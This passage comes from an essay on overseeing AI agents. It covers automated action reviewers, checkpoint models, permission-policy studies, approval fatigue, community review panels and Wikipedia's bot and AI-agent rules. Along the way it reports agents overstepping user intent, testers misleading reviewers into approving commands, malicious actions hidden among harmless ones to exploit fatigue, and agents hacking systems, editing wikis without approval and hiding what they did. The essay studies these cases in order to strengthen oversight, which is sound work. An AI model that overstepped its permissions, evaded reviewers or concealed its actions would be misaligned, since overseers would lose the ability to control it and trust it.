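Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check as a separate AI model that judges the agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Harmless actions such as reading files skip the check.

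In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked for a tidier code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

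OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. A second agent reviews the other 720 and approves 713. Codex finds a safer alternative to four of the remaining seven and asks a person about the other three.

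The reviewing agent correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which Codex overstepped its instructions. However, Trębacz and colleagues say that testers sometimes misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and that it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could do harm inside the restricted environment, where the reviewing agent doesn't check actions.

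### Choosing when to check

Checking every step is tedious, but if users check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the best points in between. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

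Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for all this. Suppose that the user has verified every step up to step i, and that the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F + W(m, j) + R(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Time to check the work at step j |
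| P | Chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right |
| Q(m) | Chance that the first error is at step m |
| D(m) | Time to look through the steps from i + 1 to m |
| F | Time to tell the agent how to fix the error |
| W(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| R(k) | Shortest expected time to finish once step k is verified |

A program finds the best next checkpoint from each step by working backwards from the end of the task. If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of a ten-step task, a check at the end means redoing nine steps, while a check after step 5 means redoing only four.

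Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people only had to consider the latest steps.

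The model is less useful for deciding which tasks need sign-off. It counts only time, so sending an email to the wrong person is no worse than the minutes it takes to redo. It also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, and that a person who checks a wrong result will notice. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't notice, and even in the first study by Zhou and colleagues, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

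### Letting users write the rules

Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

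One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote rules for spending money, sharing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
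| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. When the assistant asked to do something that some users had earlier said it should never do, they agreed in 24 of 56 cases.

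In the second row of the table, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user every time, and people still approved 46% of them. An automated check that spots problems well may not help much if it refers every problem to someone who tends to approve.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems sensible even if nobody had asked for it. The money and messages were imaginary. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

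People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found a similar gap between apparent and actual control. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely influence. For example, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval".

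Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving things because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Proposing such a rule would be safer when the user isn't in the middle of something else.

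### Fatigue and loss of skill

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering too many. It could explain why the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17% to 5%. It also leads people to turn prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved automatic approval.

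In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to show how extra review could make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set number of reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 coding actions, with a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent.

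An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and that no one has fitted to real reviewers. Turan acknowledges that real people also miss things when they are fresh.

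*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the damage goes beyond short-term fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over work get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. Yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

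They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of it, and their output will become even harder to review.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline within single sessions. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's accounts of their own experience and on research into other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing. Anthropic had earlier found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which is some evidence against a general decline.

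One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and the simplest are about workload. Reviewers could take breaks, rotate between tasks and look at related actions together. To keep their skills, they could regularly do the work without AI. They could also write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't sway them. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, which would ease the pressure on Funtowicz and Ravetz's employed expert.

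Planting known errors in the agent's work may be the most useful remedy, because it measures the catch rate directly. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 22%. An operator could put that figure into the expected-loss formula to see whether the check is worth paying for. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

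### Which approvals deserve to be called sign-off

An approval counts as sign-off if the reviewer can see what the action or plan will do, has the time and authority to refuse it, and is accountable for the outcome. The operator should also have some evidence that the reviewer catches errors. Reviewing a plan, a batch of related steps or a finished draft can meet all of these conditions, but clicking through dozens of commands in the middle of another job fails most of them.

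Approving a plan leaves a large gap, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An automated check could compare each tool call with the approved plan and stop the agent if a call departs from the plan. For tasks that need sign-off under the permission rule, it would be sensible for a person to approve the plan and the call that puts the result into effect, with an automated check on the calls in between.

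The manager would compare the boil-water notice's text and list of streets with the laboratory's order, and software would make sure the agent sends the version the manager approved. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend tying each approval to the exact action and repeating the check if details change afterwards.

An automated check can replace a person when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, and it may well do a better job. For the lead pipe ranking, though, a check could confirm that the agent used the right records and kept customers' data private, but it couldn't determine whether homes with small children should come before those with the oldest pipes. Any answer it gave would reflect a choice that its developer or the utility had made.

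Asking residents whether they accept a ranking gives those who disagree a chance to object. An AI model's prediction that they would accept it does not, even if the model might predict their views better than a manager would. The manager's approval has the same weakness, since it shows that the utility accepts the ranking, not that the families do.

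## Extended peer review of an agent's task

Under the permission rule, extended peer review lets the families who drink the water accept or reject the pipe ranking themselves. Funtowicz and Ravetz gave no procedure for it, and later writers haven't agreed on one. *Reflections on post-normal science and ethics* (2025) introduces ten papers from the field and presents them as a range of reflections, not a single doctrine. The procedure below is therefore new, but it borrows from places that have tried something similar, especially Wikipedia, whose volunteers have approved and rejected automated editors since at least 2007.

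### Why a review covers a class of tasks

If the utility's agent updated the ranking every week and twelve residents spent two hours reviewing each update, they would spend 1,248 hours a year on reviews. One thorough review, in which the same twelve people met for five eight-hour days, would take 480 hours. Most of the weekly meetings would also be pointless, because a typical update would move a few streets up or down, while the residents disagree about which homes should come first. For other tasks, reviewing single decisions would invade people's privacy, since few benefit claimants would want a panel of strangers to read their bank statements.

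Tasks in the same class have the same purpose, use the same tools and affect the same groups of people. An operator could cheat by defining the class too broadly. For example, reviewers who approved "maintenance planning" might later learn that they had approved both the pipe ranking and the timing of every water shut-off. If someone could reasonably approve one task in the class and reject another, the tasks need separate reviews.

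### The six steps

1. Identify everyone who bears the consequences, and choose reviewers from each group.
2. Give the reviewers the task description, the test evidence and a list of known failures.
3. Ask what they know that the developers don't.
4. Let them change the task's purpose, its limits and the right of appeal.
5. Run a limited trial.
6. Reopen the review after an incident, after a change of model or tools, or after a fixed period.

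### Choosing the reviewers

"Everyone with a stake" is hard to turn into a list of names. Haklay and colleagues, as summarised by Kovacic and Biggeri, criticise the extended peer community as too generic. For the pipe ranking, the obvious group is households with lead pipes, but landlords and tenants need separate representatives because the landlord may own the pipe while the tenant's children drink the water. Other customers, who pay for the work through their bills, and the repair crews who do the digging also have a stake. *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science* (Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche, 2017) distinguishes this external extension of the peer community from an internal one, which brings in experts from several disciplines. The utility might therefore add a toxicologist and an experienced plumber.

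The choice of reviewers also depends on the purpose of the review. *Political philosophy of experimentation* reads the 1993 paper as including affected people both for their local knowledge and because they ought to have a say. These motives can favour different reviewers. A retired pipe fitter may know more than anyone about what lies under the streets, while a couple who moved in last month know nothing about it but have a stake in the outcome because they have a baby. The review needs both, since it gathers knowledge and also decides whether the task goes ahead.

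An open meeting would mostly attract people with free evenings and strong opinions. Drawing names by lot from the customer list is fairer, but a small panel can still miss an important group. If one household in ten has a baby, a random panel of 20 households has a 12% chance of including no household with a baby. The utility should reserve seats for small groups that face the worst harm, and pay panel members for their time.

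Organised interests can also capture a panel. A landlords' association can send someone well prepared to every meeting, and the agent's vendor has an even stronger motive to attend. Ethicists have already found themselves isolated in AI ethics discussions that industry representatives dominated. Strumińska-Kutra and Scholl, also in Kovacic and Biggeri's collection, warn that unequal power within an extended peer community can simply give the dominant view "a more democratic face". The vendor should answer questions but have no vote, and reviewers should declare their interests. These measures would help, but a tenant would still be less confident than a lawyer.

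*Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West* (Farrell, 2011) describes a decision that involved many people but left out local residents. The German city of Bitterfeld had about 200 million litres of contaminated groundwater after a century of chemical manufacturing. Government authorities and others weighed the science, the cost and the shrinking population, and decided to leave part of the city uncleaned and rezone it for industry. There was no coordinated dialogue between the scientists and local people. On a visit in 2006, Farrell saw a sheet hanging outside a house in the area due for rezoning, with the words "let us stay, this is our home". Farrell argues that people could easily have treated the matter as technical and never asked whose purposes counted, but does not argue that the residents should have prevailed.

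### What the reviewers need and what they know

Reviewers need a plain description of the task rather than a sales presentation. It should cover what the agent will do, which tools it will use and what happens to its output. Reviewers also need the test results with their pedigree scores, and the failures that the developer or other customers have seen. If the vendor withholds any of this as confidential, the utility can treat the missing evidence as a reason to reject the task.

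Organisers also have to set aside time to discuss uncertainty. *Implementing post-normal science with or for EU policy actors* describes two rounds of interviews and workshops with people who work on European policy, which used partial and illustrative figures to start a discussion. Both rounds left little time to discuss uncertainty. The same could easily happen in a review of an agent if the demonstration takes up most of the session and leaves little time for the error rates.

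Residents can often tell whether the agent has the right facts about their street, but most can't tell whether a model's confidence is well calibrated, so the panel also needs a specialist who can. In the interview that also covers surgeons, Ravetz points to Love Canal in New York State and Flint in Michigan, where people knew they were exposed to pollution despite experts' reassurances. Like the Lyme disease case, these cases are famous because the residents were right, so the utility still needs a way to check what people tell it.

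In the pipe example, every household wants to come first and so has a motive to report a lead pipe. Checking these reports is fairly easy, because the utility can send someone to look at the pipe where it enters the house, or dig a test hole. It should check reports that move a street down the list as carefully as those that move one up, because a landlord who wants to avoid the disruption might falsely claim to have replaced a pipe.

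Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words, is harder to collect. A plumber may sense that a street's records are wrong without being able to explain why. Collecting such knowledge can take a long time, so Meisch and colleagues, also in Kovacic and Biggeri's collection, want decisions to stay provisional. The utility could let the plumber watch the agent rank streets where crews have already dug up the pipes, and point out where its reasoning looks odd.

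Ravetz has worried about quality control too. In a note on the website of InSIS, an Oxford research institute, he asks how people doing post-normal science can tell real science by good citizens from pseudo-science by "bad populists". He recalls that Krys Markowski, a student at Leeds, found a serious problem with his early ideas. An isolated community of idealists could perhaps maintain quality in academic science, but critical science takes place amid conflicts. For an agent's task, the best answer is probably to hold every factual claim to the same test, whether it comes from a resident, a professor or the vendor, though this doesn't settle disagreements about what the task is for.

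### Changing the task

Kønig and colleagues describe a Type III error, in which people frame a problem badly and assess the wrong one. The utility might have asked its agent to find the cheapest way to remove the most lead pipe, while residents care more about how soon young children stop drinking lead. Ordinary testing would miss this error because the agent could answer the utility's question perfectly and still send the crews to the wrong streets.

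Here is how a review might change the task.

| Part of the task | Utility's first proposal | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove the most lead pipe for the money | Reduce young children's exposure first |
| Evidence | The utility's pipe records | Those records plus residents' reports that staff have checked |
| Limits | The agent sends the ranking to the contractor | A manager releases it after publishing the reasons for any large change |
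| Appeal | General complaints line | A named employee rechecks a household's ranking within two weeks |

If the utility can ignore all this, the review is only a consultation. The European workshops show how easily officials can steer a discussion away from awkward subjects. The organisers wanted to explore underlying problems with the European Union's farm policy, but officials and other participants mostly talked about their progress.

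The utility should therefore promise in writing that the agent will not start until the panel approves the task, and that the panel's conditions bind the agent. This gives away less power than it may seem to, because the panel can't stop the utility from replacing pipes or change its legal duties. If the panel rejects the agent, the utility's staff must rank the streets themselves, and they may well face the same complaints.

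A rejection could still do harm if staff took much longer to do the task, and children go on drinking lead during the review itself. The utility can reduce the delay by replacing pipes already known to be lead while the review continues. It can also keep a panel ready for tasks it expects to need. *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* argues that a pandemic calls for extended peer communities even when action is urgent. But a new panel takes time to assemble, and many governments had to act before they knew how the virus spread. In an emergency, an accountable person should decide, set an early end date for the decision and bring in the panel before that date.

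### A public experiment with an AI's rules

There is some evidence that members of the public can write usable rules for an AI system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

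About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests, and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. So public involvement did not make the model noticeably worse, despite the common fear that it would.

However, Anthropic, rather than the participants, decided how to turn the statements into training material and whether to use the result in its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The participants also wrote general rules for a chatbot's answers and did not have to decide whether an agent should do a particular job that affected them. A demographic cross-section of a country is not a good panel to review a task involving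 one town's pipes.

### Trials and reopening the review

Reviewers should agree on what would count as a failed trial before they see the results. Kovacic and Biggeri describe a study of pollution and disease in the Serchio valley in Tuscany, where residents worked with the researchers. Before the study ended, the participants discussed how to interpret possible results and what each would mean for policy. They wanted to stop local institutions from twisting the results to fit decisions already made, which residents often suspected them of doing.

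The agent could rank the pipes in one district while crews dig test holes and nobody acts on the list. Residents should choose some of the places to dig. Suppose the records are badly wrong for one old estate that contains 5% of the town's homes. Thirty holes at randomly chosen addresses would have a 21% chance of missing the estate. If a resident remembers that the builders there used whatever pipe they could find, a few extra holes on the estate could reveal the errors before anyone relies on the ranking.

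The Tuscan study also had an administrative problem that could affect reviews of agents. Existing ethics procedures covered only medical experts, so the researchers had to extend them to residents who handled biological samples. It was unclear who was responsible for this, because the medical ethics committee did not consider a study designed jointly with residents to be its concern. A utility that shares customer data with reviewers needs to decide early who is responsible for extending its data-handling rules to them.

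An approval should cover the model, instructions and tools that the reviewers examined. The reviewers needn't all return for a small correction to the format of the ranking, but a new model or an incident that reveals a new kind of failure should at least trigger a repeat of the trial. Approval should expire after a year or two, so that people who have since moved to the town can take part. Before then, the utility could reopen the review whenever a set number of households complained about the same problem.

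### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

English Wikipedia has worked out many of these details for bots, programs that edit pages automatically. Its bot policy, as of 2024, gives three reasons for holding bots to high standards: they can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption. All three also apply to AI agents.

| Question | Wikipedia's practice |
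|---|---|
| What needs approval? | Each task in which a bot edits pages, uploads files or takes other logged actions |
| Who may comment? | Members of the editing community |
| Who limits the trial? | The Bot Approvals Group, experienced volunteers whom the community approves |
| Who repairs mistakes? | The bot's operator |
| Who decides? | The Bot Approvals Group, taking the discussion and trial into account |
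| How does approval end? | The group can revoke it, and it can expire if the bot and its operator are inactive for two years |

An applicant describes exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that the community wants it done. The group usually allows a short trial, during which the operator has to check the bot's edits and the bot should run slowly enough for other people to check them too. Even an approved bot normally makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit permission.

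*Bot policy/Archive 22*, from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, records an idea from an old draft of the policy that would be especially useful for agents. Tasks that did not already have widespread acceptance would get a trial of about a month, during which every edit summary would link to the approval request, so anyone who noticed an odd edit could easily join the discussion. After the trial, the group would reconsider whether the community supported the bot. A utility could likewise print the address of its review on every letter that resulted from the pipe ranking.

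Wikipedia is stricter about bots with administrators' powers, whose operators must show that the community wants the task done before the approvals group assesses the software. This order helps people decide whether they want the bot without being distracted by how technically impressive it is. The two questions resemble the distinction in Ravetz's 1971 book, discussed by Farrell, between criteria of adequacy (is the work right?) and criteria of value (is it worth doing?). Farrell argues that the two become entangled in post-normal problems. Asking about value first is still helpful, as long as reviewers can return to that question when the trial reveals something new.

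Wikipedia's community also decides how many errors are acceptable. Bots generally may not correct spelling without supervision, because too many apparent mistakes turn out to be correct in context. The permission rule is less strict about street names, which staff can compare with an official register. Wikipedia does let bots undo vandalism unsupervised when the community has accepted a particular rate of false alarms. Operators can measure that rate, but editors decide whether cleaner articles justify occasionally insulting an innocent contributor.

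Not every request needs the full process. The group can quickly approve a task that is simple and uncontroversial or that duplicates an existing one, especially if it trusts the operator. It can also quickly reject the kinds of request it often turns down. This largely answers the complaint that review delays routine work, but it depends on the judgement of whoever decides what is routine.

According to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, an editor tried in 2007 to have the Bot Approvals Group's page deleted, arguing that the group had created "a rather massive bureaucracy for itself". The page survived, and the group experimented with letting in anyone who had programming experience, had run or written bots, and understood the rules. The experiment ended after a member who had joined this way rushed through the approval of a bot that broke the bot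 policy. In April 2008, Wikipedia began listing nominations to the group alongside those for administrators, to get more of the community involved. We can't conclude much about open membership in general from one bad approval, but it does suggest that reviewers need some accountability of their own.

A small discussion can also be mistaken for general agreement. According to the bot policy, decisions by a few people on a quiet page have often caused controversy when the wider community found out, so applicants should notify the groups their bot may affect. Readers and the subjects of articles can still have a stake without seeing these discussions. The rules partly protect the subjects by barring bots from assigning people to categories and requiring a person to check the list of articles before a bot adds a sensitive category.

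### Wikipedia's treatment of AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, Wikipedia's editors had to decide how to handle both text from large language models and agents that could publish it themselves. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that by late 2025 English Wikipedia had banned AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in talk page discussions. It had also adopted a guideline against generating new articles with language models.

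An agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that it belonged to Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, and wrote articles on subjects such as AI supervision methods. Its user page disclosed that it used AI. Volunteers accepted some of its changes, but around March 6 one of them flagged an article as probably written by a language model. When editors questioned the agent, it replied that it had not applied for approval as a bot. An administrator then blocked it.

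Editing without approval was grounds for the block, even without proof that the articles were wrong. One member of the approvals group compares approval to a driving licence, since driving without one can get you into trouble however well you drive. According to Gizmodo, even a post on the agent's own blog summed up the unapproved editing and the block as "Fair".

Editors tightened the rules later that month. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that, in a discussion among more than 40 editors, participants overwhelmingly supported banning text from language models in new and existing articles. The editor who proposed the rule cited growing problems with people and AI agents. The editors' stated reason, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026), was that such text often violates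 several of the site's core policies. People may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

Forty people is a tiny share of an editing community of millions. They were not a random sample, since people who follow policy discussions tend to care a lot about policy. But other editors could have joined the discussion, and they can reopen the question. The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

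The rules leave some work for agents. Wikipedia's cofounder, Jimmy Wales, suggested in June that agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he says newer models invent facts less often but the problem is still very bad, so agents should not edit directly. Having a person decide what to do about each alert resembles sign-off.

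Review does little about operators who never apply for it. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits involved testing, and none were on pages that general readers see. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but it was deeply concerned about the effect of "rogue" agents on sites like its own, according to *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026).

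Wikipedia's editors can block an account they catch, but the families waiting for new pipes can't stop the agent and may not know that it drew up the list. An operator who copied Wikipedia's discussions without giving anyone outside the organisation the power to stop the agent would leave out what makes people take the process seriously.

### Post-normal ideas at the Dutch environmental agency

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency has probably done more than any other public body to make post-normal science part of its routine work. *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (Petersen, Cath and colleagues, 2011) traces the change to a 1999 scandal over how the agency handled uncertainty. The agency responded with its 2003 uncertainty guidance, which Funtowicz and Ravetz helped write, and guidance on stakeholder participation followed in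 2007. Petersen and colleagues say the agency had "unwittingly" begun to move away from technocratic advice.

The evaluators concluded that the agency had become more open but that the change was still at an early stage. This is encouraging, though two of them, Petersen and van der Sluijs, had helped write the guidance. Greater openness also doesn't show that outsiders caught errors the agency's own experts had missed, which is the benefit Funtowicz and Ravetz hoped for. Research on the work was still under way in 2017, when Eva Kunseler, another evaluator, completed *Government expert organisations in-between logics*, a thesis on participatory research at the agency.

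Something similar happened when the European Environment Agency turned ideas about complexity, another theme of post-normal science, into policy recommendations. According to Kovacic and Biggeri's introduction, Kovacic and Benini found that the more disruptive ideas lost much of their force because the agency had to balance opposing institutional needs. A utility's managers would be similarly tempted to accept a panel's easy suggestions and soften the rest. Publishing the panel's conditions verbatim would make this harder.

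### Science, politics and the word "review"

Critics have asked whether extended peer communities are really about the quality of science. Turnpenny, Lorenzoni and Jones raised the concern in 2006 that post-normal science contains a bias about how things ought to be without enough theory to support it, and Farrell responds to them. Some people use the term "post-normal science" for a practical method of handling difficult problems and others for a claim that science should be more democratic, which adds to the confusion.

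Farrell replies that extended peer review already happens, whether or not anyone recommends it. When the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg published *The Skeptical Environmentalist* in 2001, *The Economist* defended its claims as largely true. A Danish committee on scientific dishonesty criticised the book, a ministry overturned the committee's decision, and the committee eventually dropped the case. People well outside the relevant sciences were judging whether the book was right, though nobody had designed this as a review. For Farrell, the practical question is how to manage such judgements well.

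This fits the case of TomWikiAssist. Its operator never asked for a review, but Wikipedia's editors reviewed its work anyway, after it had started publishing. Farrell's point shows only that outsiders will judge an agent's work, however. To argue that the utility should let outsiders stop the agent, one must also claim that they might catch serious errors, or that imposing the ranking on them without their agreement would be unfair.

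Wesselink and Hoppe (2011) were more suspicious of post-normal science, which they saw as a way for activist scientists to enter politics. Funtowicz and Ravetz had insisted in 1993 that it was a type of science, not just politics or public participation. Farrell accepts that demands for equal participation can look like bids for power, and thinks post-normal science needs procedures for telling them apart. Wesselink and Hoppe's concern has some force for reviews of agents, since a campaigner who opposes all AI could join the panel and reject every task. Asking reviewers to state their factual reasons separately from their value judgments would at least show the rest of the panel what kind of objection each reviewer was making.

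Some practitioners of post-normal science make a different objection, that "extended peer review" is the wrong name for what an extended peer community does. The term suggests that somebody at the top asks for a review, receives the result and hopes for a consensus. The procedure above is open to this criticism, because the utility chooses when to begin and will probably want a simple yes.

The process would depend less on the people in charge if residents had the right to demand a review and someone other than the utility chose the panel. Panel members should also be free to disagree. If fourteen members accept the ranking and six object because it leaves tenants until last, the utility should publish the objection beside the decision and check during the trial whether the six were right.

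## When the agent should not do the task

If the panel rejects the pipe ranking, the utility's staff will have to rank the pipes themselves. The 1993 diagram doesn't include this outcome, which makes sense for sea-level rise because it will happen whether or not anyone studies it. But an operator can leave an agent's task undone or give it to a person, so the permission rule needs a separate test for refusal.

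Suppose the utility wants its agent to find households that haven't paid for three months and close their valves remotely. The households and the utility want different things, so the stakes are high and the task goes to an extended peer review panel. But perhaps the panel's approval should not be enough.

### Declining, not assigning and pausing

An agent can refuse a task by declining it when asked, or the operator can refuse by never assigning it. Pausing a task differs from refusing it because the operator still expects to go ahead once a review or trial is complete.

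| | When it happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declines | During the work | The model misses the danger, or declines harmless work |
| The operator doesn't assign the task | Before the work | Nobody foresaw the task |
| The operator pauses the task | Before or during the work | The pause never ends |

An agent can decline sensibly only if it understands its situation. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during security tests had instructions describing a simulation, and a model that believes such instructions has little reason to stop. Withholding a tool works whatever the model believes, because an agent without access to a valve can't close it. But operators can't foresee every request, so a model that declines dangerous ones is still useful.

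A pause needs an end date and an interim arrangement, or it becomes a refusal that nobody has to justify. The operator should also choose carefully where the agent stops. If it halts after deleting last month's ranking but before saving the new one, the repair crews will have no ranking to work from.

### Possible grounds for refusal

One reason an agent should not do a task is that its mistakes could cause irreversible harm and no reviewer could detect them. A review that catches no errors does not help, however large the loss, so asking a manager to sign off would only spread the blame. This reason applies only when both conditions hold. A surgeon's mistakes can be permanent, but colleagues can spot many of them in time, and an undetected error in a street name does little harm.

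This reason for not doing the task often no longer applies if the operator changes the task. For example, an agent that permanently deletes pipe records it considers duplicates could destroy the only correct record of a street, and nobody could tell afterwards. Keeping the deleted records in an archive would cost very little and solve most of the problem.

The agent should also not do a task that would seriously harm people when nobody has legitimate authority to consent for them. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the institute could agree to attacks on its own systems, but could not consent for the strangers the model affected. The rule has to be limited to serious harm because it would otherwise forbid almost everything, including correcting street names, which nobody asked the utility's customers about. It also doesn't apply when someone is entitled to decide for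 those who would be harmed, as when a legislature authorises a benefits office to stop payments even though the claimants never agreed individually.

The clearest reason for an agent not to do a task is that a review panel has rejected it, because everyone knows who decided and when. But the operator could keep submitting the task to new panels until one approves it. If each panel had a 20% chance of approving the task, five panels would give a 67% chance of at least one approval. The operator should therefore resubmit a rejected task only when something relevant has changed.

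A panel's approval is less conclusive than its rejection. On a panel of twenty, perhaps two members would come from households behind on their bills, and the other eighteen might approve disconnections they will never face. A majority that bears none of the risk has a weak claim to accept it on behalf of those who do, so the utility would still need to apply the other grounds.

The precautionary principle is more useful for deciding who has to produce the evidence than as a general rule that the agent does nothing until someone shows that the task is safe. While serious harm is plausible and the evidence is thin, the operator should pause the task and be responsible for showing that it can go ahead. This doesn't justify a permanent refusal, because doing nothing can also cause serious, irreversible harm. For example, children can keep drinking lead while a utility gathers evidence. Funtowicz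 and Ravetz also thought it imprudent to wait for all the facts.

### Where developers draw the line

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a code of conduct for its MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code ranks above the policies of the organisation running the agent, which rank above users' preferences. A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation.

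Microsoft is responding to the worry that agents will do dangerous things to finish a job. In Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls an attack in July "a warning shot". In that attack, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

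The draft code helps operators by specifying what should happen when a task and a rule conflict. An agent that reports failure may be working as intended, and Hennis recommends telling the service desk this before users find out. But a model still has to judge whether a violation is meaningful, and it could easily judge wrongly. There is also no evidence yet that the rule works. When Microsoft published the draft, it wasn't using it to train its models, and it planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis therefore advises organisations to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions and not as a control.

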